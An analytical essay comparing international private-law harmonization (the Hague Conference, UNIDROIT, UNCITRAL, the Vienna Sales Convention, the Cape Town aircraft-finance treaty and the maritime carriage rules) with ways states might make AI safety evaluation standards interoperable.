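# What private-law harmonization suggests about interoperable AI safety standards

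## Private law, safety rules and the ways states make them fit together

Private law governs relations between private parties, covering contract, property, and liability for harm. Each state has its own, and harmonization brings these laws closer together, sometimes until the rules are identical. Three intergovernmental bodies do most of this work at world level: the Hague Conference on Private International Law, the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law (UNIDROIT), and the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. When a developer tests a model under one country's safety rules and then offers it in twenty others, the authorities there can agree on common rules, accept the first country's findings, or make the developer test it again. Harmonizers of private law have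 faced these choices for more than a century, with very mixed results.

### What differing laws cost

Suppose an Indian firm sells pumps to a Polish factory and the pumps fail after three months. Whether Polish or Indian law governs the sale may determine how long the buyer can wait before complaining, and whether it can cancel the contract or only claim money. The parties may not know which country's courts will hear the dispute. A Polish judgment is of little use to the buyer if the seller keeps its assets in India and the courts there refuse to enforce it. Firms respond to such risks by hiring lawyers in both countries, raising the price, or not selling abroad.

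Economists count these expenses among transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, striking a bargain and seeing that the other side keeps it. Estrella Faria (2009), in *Future Directions of Legal Harmonisation and Law Reform*, based the modern case for harmonization on these costs and argued that outdated and unharmonized laws weigh most on small and medium-sized firms, which have little access to legal advice. The older, simpler argument was that different laws obstruct trade, so common laws will increase it. Estrella Faria conceded that nobody had ever substantiated this empirically and that it may give the law too much weight. The concession deserves to be taken seriously because Estrella Faria was then Secretary-General of UNIDROIT, which works to harmonize private law. The pump sale shows that differing laws cost money, but how much trade they prevent was still unknown in 2009.

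### The three bodies

The Hague Conference (HCCH) is the oldest. According to the HCCH, delegates from thirteen states first met in 1893 at the initiative of the Dutch jurist Tobias Asser, and a Statute that took effect in 1955 made the conference a permanent organisation. Its field is private international law, the rules that decide which country's courts hear a cross-border dispute, which country's law they apply, and whether other countries honour the outcome. For decades, Japan was the only participant from outside Europe. Basedow (2018), in *The Hague Conference and the Future of Private International Law*, describes the conventions from before the First World War as the rules of a closed club, whereas later ones are generally open to states that took no part in the negotiations. By September 2026 the conference had 95 members (94 states and the European Union), according to Shao (2026),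 in *GGI shares similarities with HCCH's multilateralism, says HCCH secretary general*.

A Hague text usually begins with a group of experts studying whether there is a problem worth solving. A working group then drafts provisions, a Special Commission of government experts turns them into a draft convention, and a diplomatic session of the members negotiates and adopts it. The members' annual council can stop a project along the way. According to HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026), in March 2026 the council received the working group's final report on a possible convention about judgments on legal parentage and declined to send the project on to a Special Commission.

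UNIDROIT was founded in 1926 and is based in Rome. Its early work consisted of discussions among professors, and in 2009 Estrella Faria thought it still had that reputation. Member states meet in a General Assembly, which approves a three-year work programme, while a smaller Governing Council recommends the projects and adopts most of the finished texts. UNIDROIT's *Annual Report — 2025* (2026) records sixteen working-group sessions on seven projects in one year, and its list of projects for 2026 to 2028 includes a study of civil liability as a way to regulate digital risks.

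The United Nations General Assembly created UNCITRAL in 1966 because it thought differences between national laws obstructed trade. UNCITRAL began with 29 member states and now has 70, which the General Assembly elects for six-year terms, aiming for a balance of regions and legal systems. All members sit in the working groups that prepare drafts, and the full commission finalises the texts at a yearly session. Other states and invited organisations attend as observers, who may join the discussion but cannot block a decision, according to UNCITRAL's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Members decide by consensus. UNCITRAL (2007), a guide to its own work, explains that they try to meet every concern, but no single state can veto the prevailing view.

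The three do not always divide their work clearly. UNIDROIT has been drafting principles on the legal nature of verified carbon credits, and a Hague expert group has been working on one of the provisions, the rule on which country's law applies. By March 2026 the two groups had not agreed on that rule.

### Conventions, model laws and principles

A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify or accede to it; signing alone is not enough. It usually enters into force only when a minimum number of states have joined. That minimum was three for UNCITRAL's 2005 convention on electronic communications and twenty for its 1978 convention on carriage by sea. Joining states must accept the text almost unchanged. Where negotiators cannot agree, they sometimes let states opt into or out of particular provisions by declaration. Declarations make it easier for states to ratify but make the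 law less uniform.

Conventions are slow because ratification can take years in each country. Amendment is worse, because some states ratify the amending protocol and others do not, which leaves different versions in force between different pairs of states. Some delegates to UNCITRAL sought a simplified amendment procedure for the electronic communications convention, but several states were unwilling to give up that much control. Estrella Faria concluded that drafters should use conventions sparingly, for matters that need strict uniformity. Where technology changes faster than parliaments can legislate, the difficulty of amendment is probably the most serious objection to a treaty.

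A model law is a text that each state may enact, with changes, as its own statute. States don't ratify it, so UNCITRAL lists enactments rather than signatories. The commission can adopt a model law at its yearly session, without the diplomatic conference or General Assembly vote that a convention needs. Uniformity depends on how closely states follow the text. They have mostly left UNCITRAL's 1985 model law on arbitration intact because its articles form a single procedure, but have rearranged the 1996 model law on electronic commerce more freely.

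The texts a level below these bind nobody by themselves. UNIDROIT's Principles of International Commercial Contracts restate general contract law; parties can adopt them in a contract, and legislators can borrow from them. Legislative guides offer recommendations where states are not ready for a common rule. Two firms can make UNCITRAL's arbitration rules apply by writing them into their contract.

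UNCITRAL lists 14 conventions, 21 model laws and 40 other texts. It reports that 185 jurisdictions have adopted at least one of the conventions and that 161 have laws based on or influenced by a model law. These figures make its record look better than it is, because the conventions include the 1958 New York Convention on arbitral awards, which is older than UNCITRAL and almost universally accepted, and because "influenced by" can mean a lot or very little. Estrella Faria judged that only a minority of binding instruments worldwide are truly successful.

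Most harmonization is meant to bring established laws closer together. UNCITRAL also describes "preventive" harmonization, in which states agree on principles for a new practice before their national laws diverge, and gives electronic commerce as the typical example.

### What a common text can settle

Whatever its form, a text can make one or more of three things common, and the pump sale shows how much each leaves alone.

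Uniform substantive rules give states the same law on the issue in dispute. If India and Poland had the same rule on how soon a buyer must complain, it would matter much less whose law governs. A common rule on court and governing law leaves the two sales laws different, but judges in both countries would apply the same one, so the parties know in advance which law will govern. Recognition applies after a court has ruled. India would give a Polish judgment legal effect without hearing the case again, even though an Indian court might have decided otherwise. States that promise recognition normally keep a public-policy exception, which lets them refuse a result that would violate their fundamental principles.

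Recognition is often not the easiest approach to agree on, even though it requires no state to change its law of sale, and Basedow explains why. Courts repeatedly need foreign courts' help to deliver papers or collect evidence abroad, so states readily join conventions on such matters. Refusing to enforce a foreign judgment harms the winning party but neither court, so governments feel little pressure to act.

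### From legal requirement to market access

Safety rules belong mostly to public law. The state imposes them, and a regulator enforces them. They are applied to a product in several steps. For an electric kettle, the law sets a general requirement, for instance that the kettle must not give its user a shock. A technical standard, usually written by a specialised standards body, makes the requirement measurable by stating what voltage the insulation must withstand and for how long. A laboratory runs the test. A certification body reads the laboratory's report, perhaps inspects the factory, and issues a certificate. The certificate gives the maker market access, the right to put the kettle on sale.

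Conformity assessment is the checking in the middle of this chain, whether by test, inspection or audit. Through accreditation, another body formally confirms that the laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. Not every product goes through every step, and many laws let makers of low-risk goods test their products and declare conformity themselves.

An AI model could go through the same process. The requirement might prohibit releasing a model that gives serious help to a person trying to make a biological weapon. The standard would specify which tasks evaluators give the model, how many attempts it gets, whether they first turn off its safeguards, and what score is too high. An evaluator would run the tasks, a certifier would attest to the result, an accreditation body would vouch for the evaluator and the certifier, and an authority would admit the model to the market. If the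 standard's tasks miss the dangerous ability, the model will pass even if the evaluator runs them correctly and the certifier is properly accredited.

### Three meanings of "interoperable"

Suppose an evaluator in country A tests such a model and the developer wants to offer it in country B. Calling the two countries' standards interoperable could describe any of three situations.

A and B may both forbid, in the same words, the release of a model that gives "serious help". But A's evaluator sets the model 200 written tasks, while B's has biologists work alongside it for two weeks. Although knowing what it must achieve helps the developer design safeguards, it still pays for two evaluations that may contradict each other.

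Or they may share the test method. Both run the same 200 tasks in the same way, and the model completes 30 of them, or 15 per cent. If A allows up to 20 per cent and B only 10, the model passes in A and fails in B. The figures are now comparable, but B is not obliged to trust A's evaluator and may want to run the tasks again.

Alternatively, B may accept the result, in either a narrow or a wide form. In the narrow form, B trusts A's evaluator and accepts the test data, but it applies its own limit of 10 per cent to the 15 per cent result and keeps the model out. In the wide form, B trusts A's limit as well, so it accepts A's verdict and lets the model in. The developer has paid for only one evaluation in either case, but the level of protection for B's public is quite different.

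Strictly, standards are interoperable when work done to satisfy one regime also counts, in whole or part, in another. A shared requirement, the equivalent of uniform substantive rules in private law, hardly meets that definition on its own. Accepting the results of work done under another regime corresponds to recognition in private law. It is mutual recognition when states accept each other's results while keeping their own rules, and managed mutual recognition when they also limit its scope, check each other's systems beforehand, monitor them afterwards and reserve the right to withdraw. Private law's rules on which country's law governs have only a faint counterpart in safety regulation. A Polish judge will apply Indian contract law when those rules require it, whereas a product-safety authority nearly always applies its own country's rules.

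### Where the comparison is weakest

Private law mostly settles disputes between parties who chose to deal with each other, whereas safety rules protect third parties who made no such choice. The harmonizers have deliberately kept to private law. UNCITRAL says that its texts cover transactions between businesses and leave consumer protection to each state. Its sales convention does not cover goods that the seller knows are for household use, or injuries to people caused by goods sold under it.

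This difference affects recognition. The buyer and seller of the pumps can price a legal risk, insure against it or decline the deal, and if India enforces a mistaken Polish judgment, one firm that had a chance to be heard loses money. If country B accepts a mistaken evaluation of a dangerous model, the people who suffer may never have heard of the model. The evaluator's task is also harder, because it has to predict a failure, while a court examines one that has already happened. A safety authority therefore has better reasons than a court to insist on checking for itself, and the success of an arrangement in contract law is weak evidence that it would work for safety.

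The line between private law and safety rules is not clean, though. Accident liability is private law, but it applies between strangers. The Hague conventions on intercountry adoption and child abduction protect children who had no say, and about a hundred states had joined each by 2018, by Basedow's count. Under these conventions, governments with very different family laws act on each other's findings about a child's safety.

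## The Vienna Sales Convention and the attempt at one law of sale

Governments began working around 1930 on a common law for sales like that of the Indian pumps to the Polish factory. The main result is the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), which a diplomatic conference in Vienna adopted in 1980. UNCITRAL (2026) listed 97 parties on 1 September 2026, among them Poland, China, Japan and the United States. India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United Kingdom have not joined.

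### From two conventions to one

An earlier attempt had failed. In 1964 a conference at The Hague produced two conventions, one on forming sales contracts and the other on the sale itself. Both entered into force in 1972, but only a handful of states joined. Britain joined on the condition that the uniform law would apply only where the parties had chosen it, and British traders seem never to have done so. According to *The CISG and the United Kingdom* (Hayward, Zeller and Andersen, 2018), the two conventions are still technically in force, though nobody uses them. Critics thought the drafters had paid too little attention to differences among the world's legal systems.

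Reviving the project was one of UNCITRAL's first tasks. In 1968, according to *United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods*, an entry in the LegaCarta database of trade treaties, the commission asked states whether they meant to join the 1964 conventions, and why. Based on their answers, it decided to rework both texts into one that countries with different legal, social and economic systems could accept. Sixty-two states took part over thirteen years. The new convention needed ten ratifications to enter into force, and it passed that number when China, Italy and the United States joined on the same day in December 1986, according to the dates in *United Nations Convention on contracts for the International sale of goods*, the Dutch government's treaty record in Verdragenbank. It entered into force on 1 January 1988.

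### What the convention settles

The CISG applies automatically when the seller and buyer have their places of business in two states that have both joined the convention. Under Article 1(1)(b), it also applies when a court's rules on governing law lead to the law of a state that has joined. If those rules led to Polish law in the pump sale, the court would apply the CISG, because the convention is part of Polish law. If they led to Indian law, the ordinary Indian law of sale would govern.

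The convention covers the making of the contract, each side's duties and the remedies for breach. Under Article 35, the pumps must match the contract and be fit for the ordinary use of such pumps. The buyer must examine them promptly and tell the seller about a defect within a reasonable time after it discovered or should have discovered it, and normally within two years of delivery. A buyer who waits too long usually loses the right to complain. A buyer who complains in time can claim damages, but can cancel the contract for defective goods only if the breach is "fundamental", which means roughly that it deprives the buyer of most of what it was entitled to expect. A leaking seal that a mechanic can replace in an hour would hardly qualify, but motors that burn out after three months probably would.

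Such open terms made agreement possible, but they also draw the most criticism. Hayward and colleagues favour British accession but see merit in the complaint that the convention is vague about cancellation. If a buyer cancels and a court later finds that the defect was not serious enough, the buyer has itself committed a fundamental breach, so a cautious buyer may not dare to cancel at all. English law lets buyers cancel more readily. Palawatta (2026), in *The Limits of Buyer Protection under the CISG*, adds that the drafters assumed firms of similar bargaining power and legal skill, so the strict notice rules are hardest on very small buyers. In Palawatta's view, English law does not recognise their weakness either.

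### Validity and other gaps

Article 4 leaves the validity of the contract and its clauses to national law. Suppose the pump seller's standard terms exclude all liability for defects. The convention defines what counts as a defect, but the applicable national law determines whether the exclusion is enforceable, and Polish and Indian law may differ. National law also determines whether a contract is valid when one side obtained it by fraud or signed it by mistake. A clause like the seller's can therefore defeat the convention's uniform duties under one country's law but not under another's.

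Hoekstra (2021) explains in *Political barriers in the ratification of international commercial law conventions* that the convention's drafters dropped issues they could not agree on, whether because legal traditions were too far apart, public policy was involved, or states would not give up a strong national rule. The remaining text mostly reflected the wishes of those who wanted the least harmonization.

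Pate (2010), in *The Future of Harmonization*, considers such fragments a defect of conventions in general and prefers non-binding rules that grow out of business practice. Pate's main example is the International Chamber of Commerce's rules on letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay an exporter who presents the right documents. Banks in about 180 countries follow these rules without a treaty. The comparison with the CISG is not quite fair, because banks had largely settled on one practice before the Chamber wrote it down, as Pate acknowledges, whereas buyers and sellers work under dozens of different national laws.

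### Opting out and reading alike

Under Article 6 the parties can exclude the convention or change almost any of its rules, but they need to do so clearly. A clause that merely chooses the law of a member state normally includes the convention, although arbitrators have not always agreed. In a 1994 case in Florence between an Italian seller and a Japanese buyer, the contract named "Italian law", and two of the three arbitrators applied Italy's domestic sales law instead of the convention.

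States have fewer choices. By declaration, a state can leave out the rules on making a contract (Article 92), exclude sales between its businesses and those in states with closely related laws (Article 94), refuse to apply the convention where only the rules on governing law lead to it (Article 95), or keep its own requirement that contracts be in writing (Article 96). One state's choice can affect courts elsewhere. Germany has announced that its courts need not apply the CISG when their rules on governing law lead to the law of a state that has used Article 95.

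Many states have since given up their declarations. The Verdragenbank record shows that between 2011 and 2014 Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Norway accepted the rules on making a contract, though not for sales among themselves. Between 2004 and 2015, Estonia, Latvia, China, Lithuania and Hungary dropped their requirement that contracts be in writing. These changes made the convention more uniform without any amendment. But North Korea and Laos both made declarations when they joined in 2019.

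Courts in different countries can interpret the same words differently, and no international court has final authority over the CISG's meaning. Article 7 therefore requires judges to consider the convention's international character and the need to apply it uniformly. Legal writers use the term "homeward trend" for judges' tendency to read the text through their own national law instead. For example, a judge whose own commercial code expects complaints within days may find that a buyer who took a month to complain did not act within a "reasonable time", while a judge used to longer deadlines may accept the delay.

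UNCITRAL's remedy is to publish summaries of decisions, so that judges can see how foreign courts have ruled. UNCITRAL (2026) reports 82 cases from at least 36 jurisdictions for 2025. The CISG was the largest topic, at 22.4 per cent, or fewer than twenty cases. Kashiwagi (2007), in *Accession by Japan to the Vienna Sales Convention (CISG)*, counted about 1,600 cases in English in Pace University's database, and guessed that Japanese courts had decided fewer than 50 disputes over international sales under their own law. Kashiwagi concluded that the CISG had become more predictable than the Japanese Civil Code. That is plausible for a country with little litigation, but a large number of cases helps only if judges read them and the decisions agree.

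### Why the United Kingdom has not joined

British delegates helped draft the convention, and in 1989 an official report recommended joining. Moss (2005), the official whose unit handled the matter, explains in *Why the United Kingdom Has Not Ratified the CISG* that ministers had more urgent laws to pass and hardly anyone was asking for this one. About every six months someone, usually the same person, wrote to ask when Britain would ratify.

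In 1989 the government sent out 1,500 consultation documents and received 55 replies, with 28 in favour, 17 against and 10 neutral. In 1997 it sent out 450 and received 36, with 26 in favour, 7 against and 3 neutral. Supporters outnumbered opponents both times, but the opponents included BP, Shell, the chemicals company ICI and the employers' federation in 1989, and BP, the Law Society and the Commercial Bar Association in 1997. British Telecom was in favour provided it could exclude the convention from its own contracts.

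Ministers approved accession after 1997, and officials drafted a bill for a member of the House of Lords to introduce, but it stalled when the member fell seriously ill. In 2004 officials looked for a way around Parliament, using a type of order that let ministers remove or reduce a burden in existing legislation. Government lawyers advised that joining the convention would do neither. Officials then held two poorly attended meetings. Business representatives feared that joining would cause more disputes and take work from London's courts and arbitrators, while arbitrators and academics thought that London might suffer if Britain stayed out.

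Sono (2008), in *Japan's Accession to the CISG*, takes the English objections more seriously. English contract law favors certainty over fairness in the individual case, which suits commodity trade because a buyer needs to know at once whether it may reject a cargo. Sono replies that commodity traders could keep English law by adding a few words to their contracts to exclude the CISG. Joining would then change little for the firms that opposed it most, so it would do them little harm, but they would also have no reason to ask for it. Hoekstra adds that the smaller firms with more to gain from a common law can rarely afford to lobby for it.

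### Why Japan joined late

Japan also took part in the drafting and then hesitated. Its Ministry of Justice set up an informal study group in 1989, but the work stopped in the early 1990s. Sono, a law professor who later prepared the accession inside the ministry, says the direct cause was a lack of staff, because the ministry needed its lawyers for insolvency and company law after Japan's asset-price bubble collapsed. Demand was also lacking. Only about thirty states had joined the CISG, few cases had been decided, and the large trading companies did not want to pay to learn a new law. They said they would exclude it anyway, and clauses excluding the CISG became so routine that they appeared in contracts that had nothing to do with sales.

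The ministry resumed the work in October 2006. Its legislative backlog had eased, membership in the convention had more than doubled, and China's share of Japan's foreign trade had risen from under 4 per cent in 1990 to nearly 20 per cent. China was a party, and a shared law was an attractive alternative to arguing over whose law should govern. Courts and arbitrators had also already applied the convention to Japanese buyers and sellers. Sono's search of the Pace database found ten such cases, eight of them in China, where several tribunals had mistakenly treated Japan as a party. Japan acceded in July 2008, and the convention entered into force there in August 2009.

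Japanese businesses came to accept the convention, but without much enthusiasm. Sono reports that the trading companies had begun to see savings in a law that so many countries shared. Kashiwagi, who had sat in the first study group as a trading company's in-house lawyer, thought large firms were still largely indifferent in 2007 and had no reason to object. They sold abroad through their own subsidiaries, so a dispute with a foreign customer was usually a domestic matter in that customer's country.

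Japan was also cautious about uniform law outside sales. Kozuka, in *Idiosyncrasies of Japan and Asia towards the Harmonisation of Law*, examined 114 uniform-law texts as of January 2017 and found that Japan had accepted 24, against an average of 31 for European jurisdictions and 19 for the world. Asian jurisdictions averaged 13 and Latin American ones 18, although legal systems differ much more within Asia than within Latin America. If states joined mainly to remove differences between neighbours' laws, Asian jurisdictions should have accepted more texts than Latin American ones.

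### How much traders use it

Ratifications show what governments have accepted, but it is harder to tell how often the convention governs actual sales, because firms exclude it in private contracts that nobody collects. Hayward and colleagues cite estimates that it could govern over 80 per cent of the world's trade in goods, but that is an upper limit that ignores opt-outs. British Telecom's reply and the Japanese standard clauses suggest that exclusion was common among large firms. Dennis, in *The Guiding Role of the CISG and the UNIDROIT Principles*, maintains that firms increasingly choose the convention, and cites two papers from a 2007 congress. The title of one, *Changing the Opt-Out Tradition in the United States*, suggests that American lawyers were still in the habit of excluding the convention at the time.

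Exclusion also affects which firms the convention covers, since firms with lawyers can weigh it and opt out, while firms without them get it by default. Sono expected small and medium-sized Japanese companies to benefit most because the convention spares them research into foreign law. Palawatta's criticism is that the same kind of firm may lose its claim because it didn't know how quickly to complain. Both can be right, since the convention can help a firm checking its position before the sale and hurt one trying to reject defective goods after it.

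The effect on the volume of trade is more uncertain still. Hoekstra cites a 2015 European Commission finding that 39 per cent of EU businesses that did not trade abroad gave differing contract laws as one reason. The figure is based on firms' own accounts and does not measure lost sales. By then, 24 of the EU's 28 members were already parties to the CISG, so either the convention had not removed the obstacle or the firms had other parts of contract law in mind, such as consumer protection. Comparing a country's trade before and after it joined the convention would not settle the matter, because many eastern European states joined in the early 1990s, when they were also opening their economies, and their trade would have changed anyway.

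The convention's influence on national legislation is easier to see. China used it as an essential reference for its 1999 contract law, so a firm that excludes the CISG and chooses Chinese law still gets some of the convention's ideas. Japanese scholars first regarded the requirement of a fundamental breach as foreign, but later began to read the same requirement into the Civil Code's rules on cancellation.

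### Two attempts at a broader text

In 2012 Switzerland proposed that UNCITRAL consider going beyond the convention, which it called a piecemeal work that covered only sales. The Swiss also objected that UNIDROIT's contract principles applied only if the parties adopted them. Supporters wanted a binding convention on all kinds of international contracts between businesses. UNCITRAL replied that the gaps existed mainly because states had been unable to agree, and that there was no sign that they could agree now. It also doubted that it had the resources. The commission asked its secretariat to hold meetings on the idea. In 2013, after an American proposal, it settled on a colloquium for the convention's 35th anniversary, but it never began drafting.

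Dennis, a United States government lawyer who argued against the Swiss plan, added that no traders had asked for a new treaty and that negotiating one might discourage states from joining the CISG. The broader treaty has not been drafted, and the CISG has grown from 79 parties in mid-2013 to 97. UN Information Service (2023) announced Rwanda as the 97th party in September 2023, and no state has joined since.

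In 2011 the European Commission proposed a Common European Sales Law. It would have given each member state a second sales law, identical across the EU, which the parties to a cross-border sale could choose instead of the national one. It would also have covered areas that the CISG avoids, including consumer sales, mistake, fraud and unfair terms. The EU's Court of Justice could have given binding interpretations of it, whereas the CISG has no common court. British opposition was so strong that some in the City of London came to favour joining the CISG to keep the European text out. By December 2015 the Commission had effectively abandoned the project in favour of narrower rules on digital content and online sales.

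## Industries for and against a common rule in aircraft finance, sea carriage and AI liability

Large firms could be indifferent to the sales convention because they can exclude it with one sentence in a contract. It is harder for firms to be indifferent when a rule decides which of two known groups bears a loss. When an airline fails, either the owners and financiers of its aircraft or its other creditors lose money. When a ship's officer runs the ship aground, either the cargo owner or the shipowner pays for the spoiled goods, usually through an insurer. These groups have trade associations, which can work out what a draft would cost their members before the diplomats meet. After an accident involving AI software, the loss falls either on the firms that make or use it or on the people it harms, but nobody knows in advance who those people will be.

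### A security right for aircraft

Most legal systems judge rights in a movable object by the law of the place where it is. An airliner can be in four countries in a day, so a bank that has lent money against one cannot be sure that a local court will respect its claim. In 2001 a diplomatic conference in Cape Town adopted the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment to remove that doubt, with a protocol that adapts it to aircraft. Both entered into force in March 2006. According to UNIDROIT, 90 states and the European Union had joined the convention by the end of 2025, and 87 states and the EU had joined the protocol.

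The treaty creates a new property right, the international interest. A lender acquires one through a security agreement, a seller by keeping title until the buyer has paid, and a lessor by leasing the aircraft out. The agreement must be in writing and identify the aircraft by manufacturer, model and serial number. The creditor then records the interest in an online registry in Dublin, which anyone can search. A registered interest outranks any registered later and any unregistered one, even if the unregistered interest is older and the creditor who registered knew about it. This rule is harsh on creditors who neglect to register, but it means courts don't have to decide who knew what.

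If the airline stops paying, a lender may seize the aircraft and sell or lease it, and a lessor may end the lease and take the aircraft back. A creditor with evidence of default can also ask a court to protect or hand over the aircraft before trial. Possession alone is of limited use because a new airline abroad cannot register the aircraft until the previous registry removes it. The protocol therefore lets the original airline sign an authorisation in advance that obliges its aviation authority to deregister the aircraft and allow its export when the creditor asks.

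Lenders care most about insolvency, when courts commonly freeze all claims against the debtor. Under the protocol's "Alternative A", the insolvency administrator must give up the aircraft unless it pays the arrears and promises to keep to the contract within a fixed waiting period, often sixty days, which the court cannot extend. This closely follows a sixty-day rule for aircraft that United States bankruptcy law already had. "Alternative B" gives the court more discretion.

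States choose among these rules by declaration. The advance authorisation and the insolvency alternatives apply only if a state opts in, while the article on pre-trial court orders applies unless a state opts out. Each state must declare whether creditors may act without a court's permission, and it can list claims, such as unpaid wages, that outrank a registered interest. Convention members may therefore protect lenders to very different degrees, but a lender can look up the declarations before setting a price.

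### What the protection is worth

In 1998 Anthony Saunders and Ingo Walter, finance professors at New York University, assessed the draft treaty and predicted gains of several billion dollars a year. They reasoned that lenders charge for the risk of a long and uncertain repossession, so making recovery quick and predictable should lower the cost of borrowing. Airlines would keep part of the saving, and manufacturers would sell more aircraft. The gains depended on clear priority between creditors and on prompt enforcement that survives the airline's bankruptcy, so a state that joined without opting into a strong insolvency rule would get much less. The forecast can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe what airlines would have paid without the treaty.

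Governments then added a more visible reward. The members of an OECD agreement on aircraft export credits, which sets the lowest premium their agencies may charge, allow a discount of up to 10 per cent for airlines in states that have made a list of creditor-friendly declarations. The list includes Alternative A with a waiting period of at most sixty days. If the premium on a guaranteed loan is $4 million, the airline saves up to $400,000. The discount gave borrowers' governments a reason to choose the rule that lenders wanted, although it matters only to airlines that use export credit.

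### When airlines fail

India joined the Cape Town Convention in 2008 but did not pass an act to put it into domestic law. When the airline Go First entered insolvency in May 2023, the general freeze on creditors' claims covered its leased aircraft, so the lessors could not recover them. The Aviation Working Group, an industry body that scores how well states comply with the treaty, cut India's score from 63.5 to 50, according to Free Press Journal's *Aviation Working Group Downgrades India's Rating To 'Negative'*. In October 2023 the Indian government exempted aircraft from the freeze, and in April 2024 the Delhi High Court ordered the aviation authority to deregister Go First's fleet. The group raised the score to 61 in November 2024, according to AZB & Partners' *Cape Town Convention Compliance* (2024), and took India off its watchlist.

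The group is hardly neutral. ThePrint reports that Airbus and Boeing co-chair it and that its members include large lessors and banks such as Goldman Sachs. Yet its scores can raise the cost of leasing, and it does much of the work a treaty secretariat might do. *Organisation's activity in 2025* (UNIDROIT, 2025) reports that the group helped Cambodia and Thailand implement the protocol that year, advised the Democratic Republic of Congo, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam on compliance, and published model legislation. The company that runs the registry paid for some of UNIDROIT's promotion of the treaty.

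India passed its act in 2025. According to Allen & Gledhill (2026), the draft rules alarmed lessors because they included a parallel national register and gave priority to some claims that India's declarations did not appear to cover. The government issued the final rules on 30 January 2026. Cirium's *Indian aviation* (2026) concludes that the act and rules now override the insolvency freeze and have strengthened lessors' confidence. The Indian law firm ELP (2026) says the earlier uncertainty raised leasing costs and insurance premiums. That is likely, but rents also depend on the airline's finances and aircraft availability, so the treaty's effect is hard to isolate.

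Australia's courts applied the treaty but ruled against a lessor. After Virgin Australia became insolvent in 2020, the owner of four leased engines argued that the treaty's duty to "give possession" meant returning them to Florida at the airline's expense, as the lease required. A trial judge agreed, but an appeal court ruled that the administrators only had to let the owner collect them, and the High Court of Australia upheld that ruling in 2022. Other countries' courts may read the phrase differently, as can happen with the sales convention.

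The treaty failed most clearly in Russia, which had joined it. After Western sanctions forced lessors to end their leases in 2022, the Russian government let airlines re-register the aircraft in Russia and keep flying them. This affected more than 400 aircraft worth around $10 billion. The lessors claimed on their insurance, and in June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that war-risk policies covered the losses of AerCap and several others. The threat of more expensive leases gave India's government a reason to comply, but Russia was already cut off from Western finance, so the same threat gave it little reason to.

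### Trains, satellites and tractors

UNIDROIT has tried the same design on three other kinds of equipment, with much weaker results. The rail protocol, adopted in Luxembourg in 2007, entered into force only in March 2024. At the end of 2025 it had six member states (Gabon, Luxembourg, Paraguay, South Africa, Spain and Sweden) and the EU's approval. Each registry entry must identify the exact locomotive a creditor is claiming, but rolling stock has no worldwide serial numbers like those of aircraft, so a United Nations committee had to write model rules for marking it permanently. Many railways also belong to states, which can borrow cheaply without offering their trains as security.

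The space protocol of 2012 met organised opposition from the industry it was meant to help. Large satellite operators, manufacturers and their trade associations told governments that they could already raise money and that another layer of law would make deals slower and more expensive. A lender cannot physically seize a satellite in orbit, so it needs the control codes and a new operating licence, which governments may refuse for security reasons. The protocol also lets states delay a creditor for several months when a satellite provides a public service. Smaller start-ups with few other assets might have gained more, but they had less influence. Only Paraguay has joined the protocol, and in 2025 UNIDROIT set up a group to persuade governments and the industry to support it.

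The protocol on mining, agricultural and construction equipment, adopted in 2019, has the support of manufacturers' associations in Europe and the United States, but Paraguay is its only member state. UNIDROIT signed a contract with a registry operator in December 2025, before there were enough ratifications for the registry to open. According to UNIDROIT's *Report* (2025), Roy Goode, the English lawyer who shaped the Cape Town system, concluded early in his career that uniform private law succeeds when the relevant industry supports and takes part in it. The equipment protocol suggests that industry support is not enough, at least in the first six years. An excavator often stays in one country for its whole life, so its lender has less need for an international right. Also, nobody has yet offered governments anything like the export-credit discount.

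### Carriers, cargo owners and the Hague Rules

A bill of lading is a carrier's receipt for a cargo and normally sets out the terms of carriage. Nineteenth-century shipowners used it to exclude liability even for their crews' carelessness. The United States restricted the practice in 1893, and New Zealand, Australia and Canada had followed by 1910. All four depended heavily on foreign ships to carry their exports. The Comité Maritime International (CMI), an association of maritime lawyers, drafted common rules between 1907 and 1921, according to its collection of papers, *The Dossier*. States adopted them as the Hague Rules in 1924.

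The Hague Rules split the risk between carriers and cargo owners. Carriers had to take reasonable care to make the ship seaworthy and to look after the cargo, and no clause in the bill of lading could release them from these duties. In return, they owed nothing for losses caused by the crew's negligent navigation, and never more than £100 per package unless the shipper had declared a higher value. If the Indian pumps go to Poland by sea and rust because the crew stowed them badly, the carrier pays up to the limit, but if they rust because an officer misread a chart and ran the ship onto a reef, the factory or its insurer bears the loss.

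Inflation and containers made the old limit badly outdated. A 1968 protocol raised it and added an alternative based on weight, creating the Hague-Visby Rules, and a 1979 protocol restated the limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. Many developing countries owned cargo rather than ships and wanted to change the division of risk itself. At the request of UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, UNCITRAL prepared the Hamburg Rules of 1978. These rules make the carrier liable unless it proves that it, its crew and its agents did everything reasonable to avoid the loss, and they remove the defence of negligent navigation. LegaCarta's *United Nations Convention on the Carriage of Goods by Sea* gives their limit as 835 SDR per package or 2.5 SDR per kilogram, whichever is higher. The Rotterdam Rules of 2008 also drop the defence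 and raise the limit again.

| Rules | Does the carrier pay for negligent navigation? | Limit for a 500 kg crate | States bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague (1924) | No | £100 | About 70 |
| Hague-Visby (1968, with the 1979 limits) | No | 1,000 SDR | A little over 20 |
| Hamburg (1978) | Yes | 1,250 SDR | 36 |
| Rotterdam (2008) | Yes | 1,500 SDR | 5 ratifications, not in force |

The first two counts come from two Dutch Treaty Database records, *International Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* and *Protocol to amend the International Convention for the unification of certain rules*. Some states belong to both agreements, so the counts overlap. They also understate the reach of the older rules, since countries such as India have enacted versions of them without joining the treaty.

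### Rival regimes at sea

The Hamburg Rules did not enter into force until November 1992. Seven of the first twenty states to join were landlocked, as are twelve of today's 36 parties. The United States, Germany, France and Singapore signed but never ratified. UNCITRAL lists Ecuador as the latest party, bound since August 2026 after signing in 1978. States with large merchant fleets had little reason to accept a heavier burden for their carriers, and exporters in those states could already insure their cargo.

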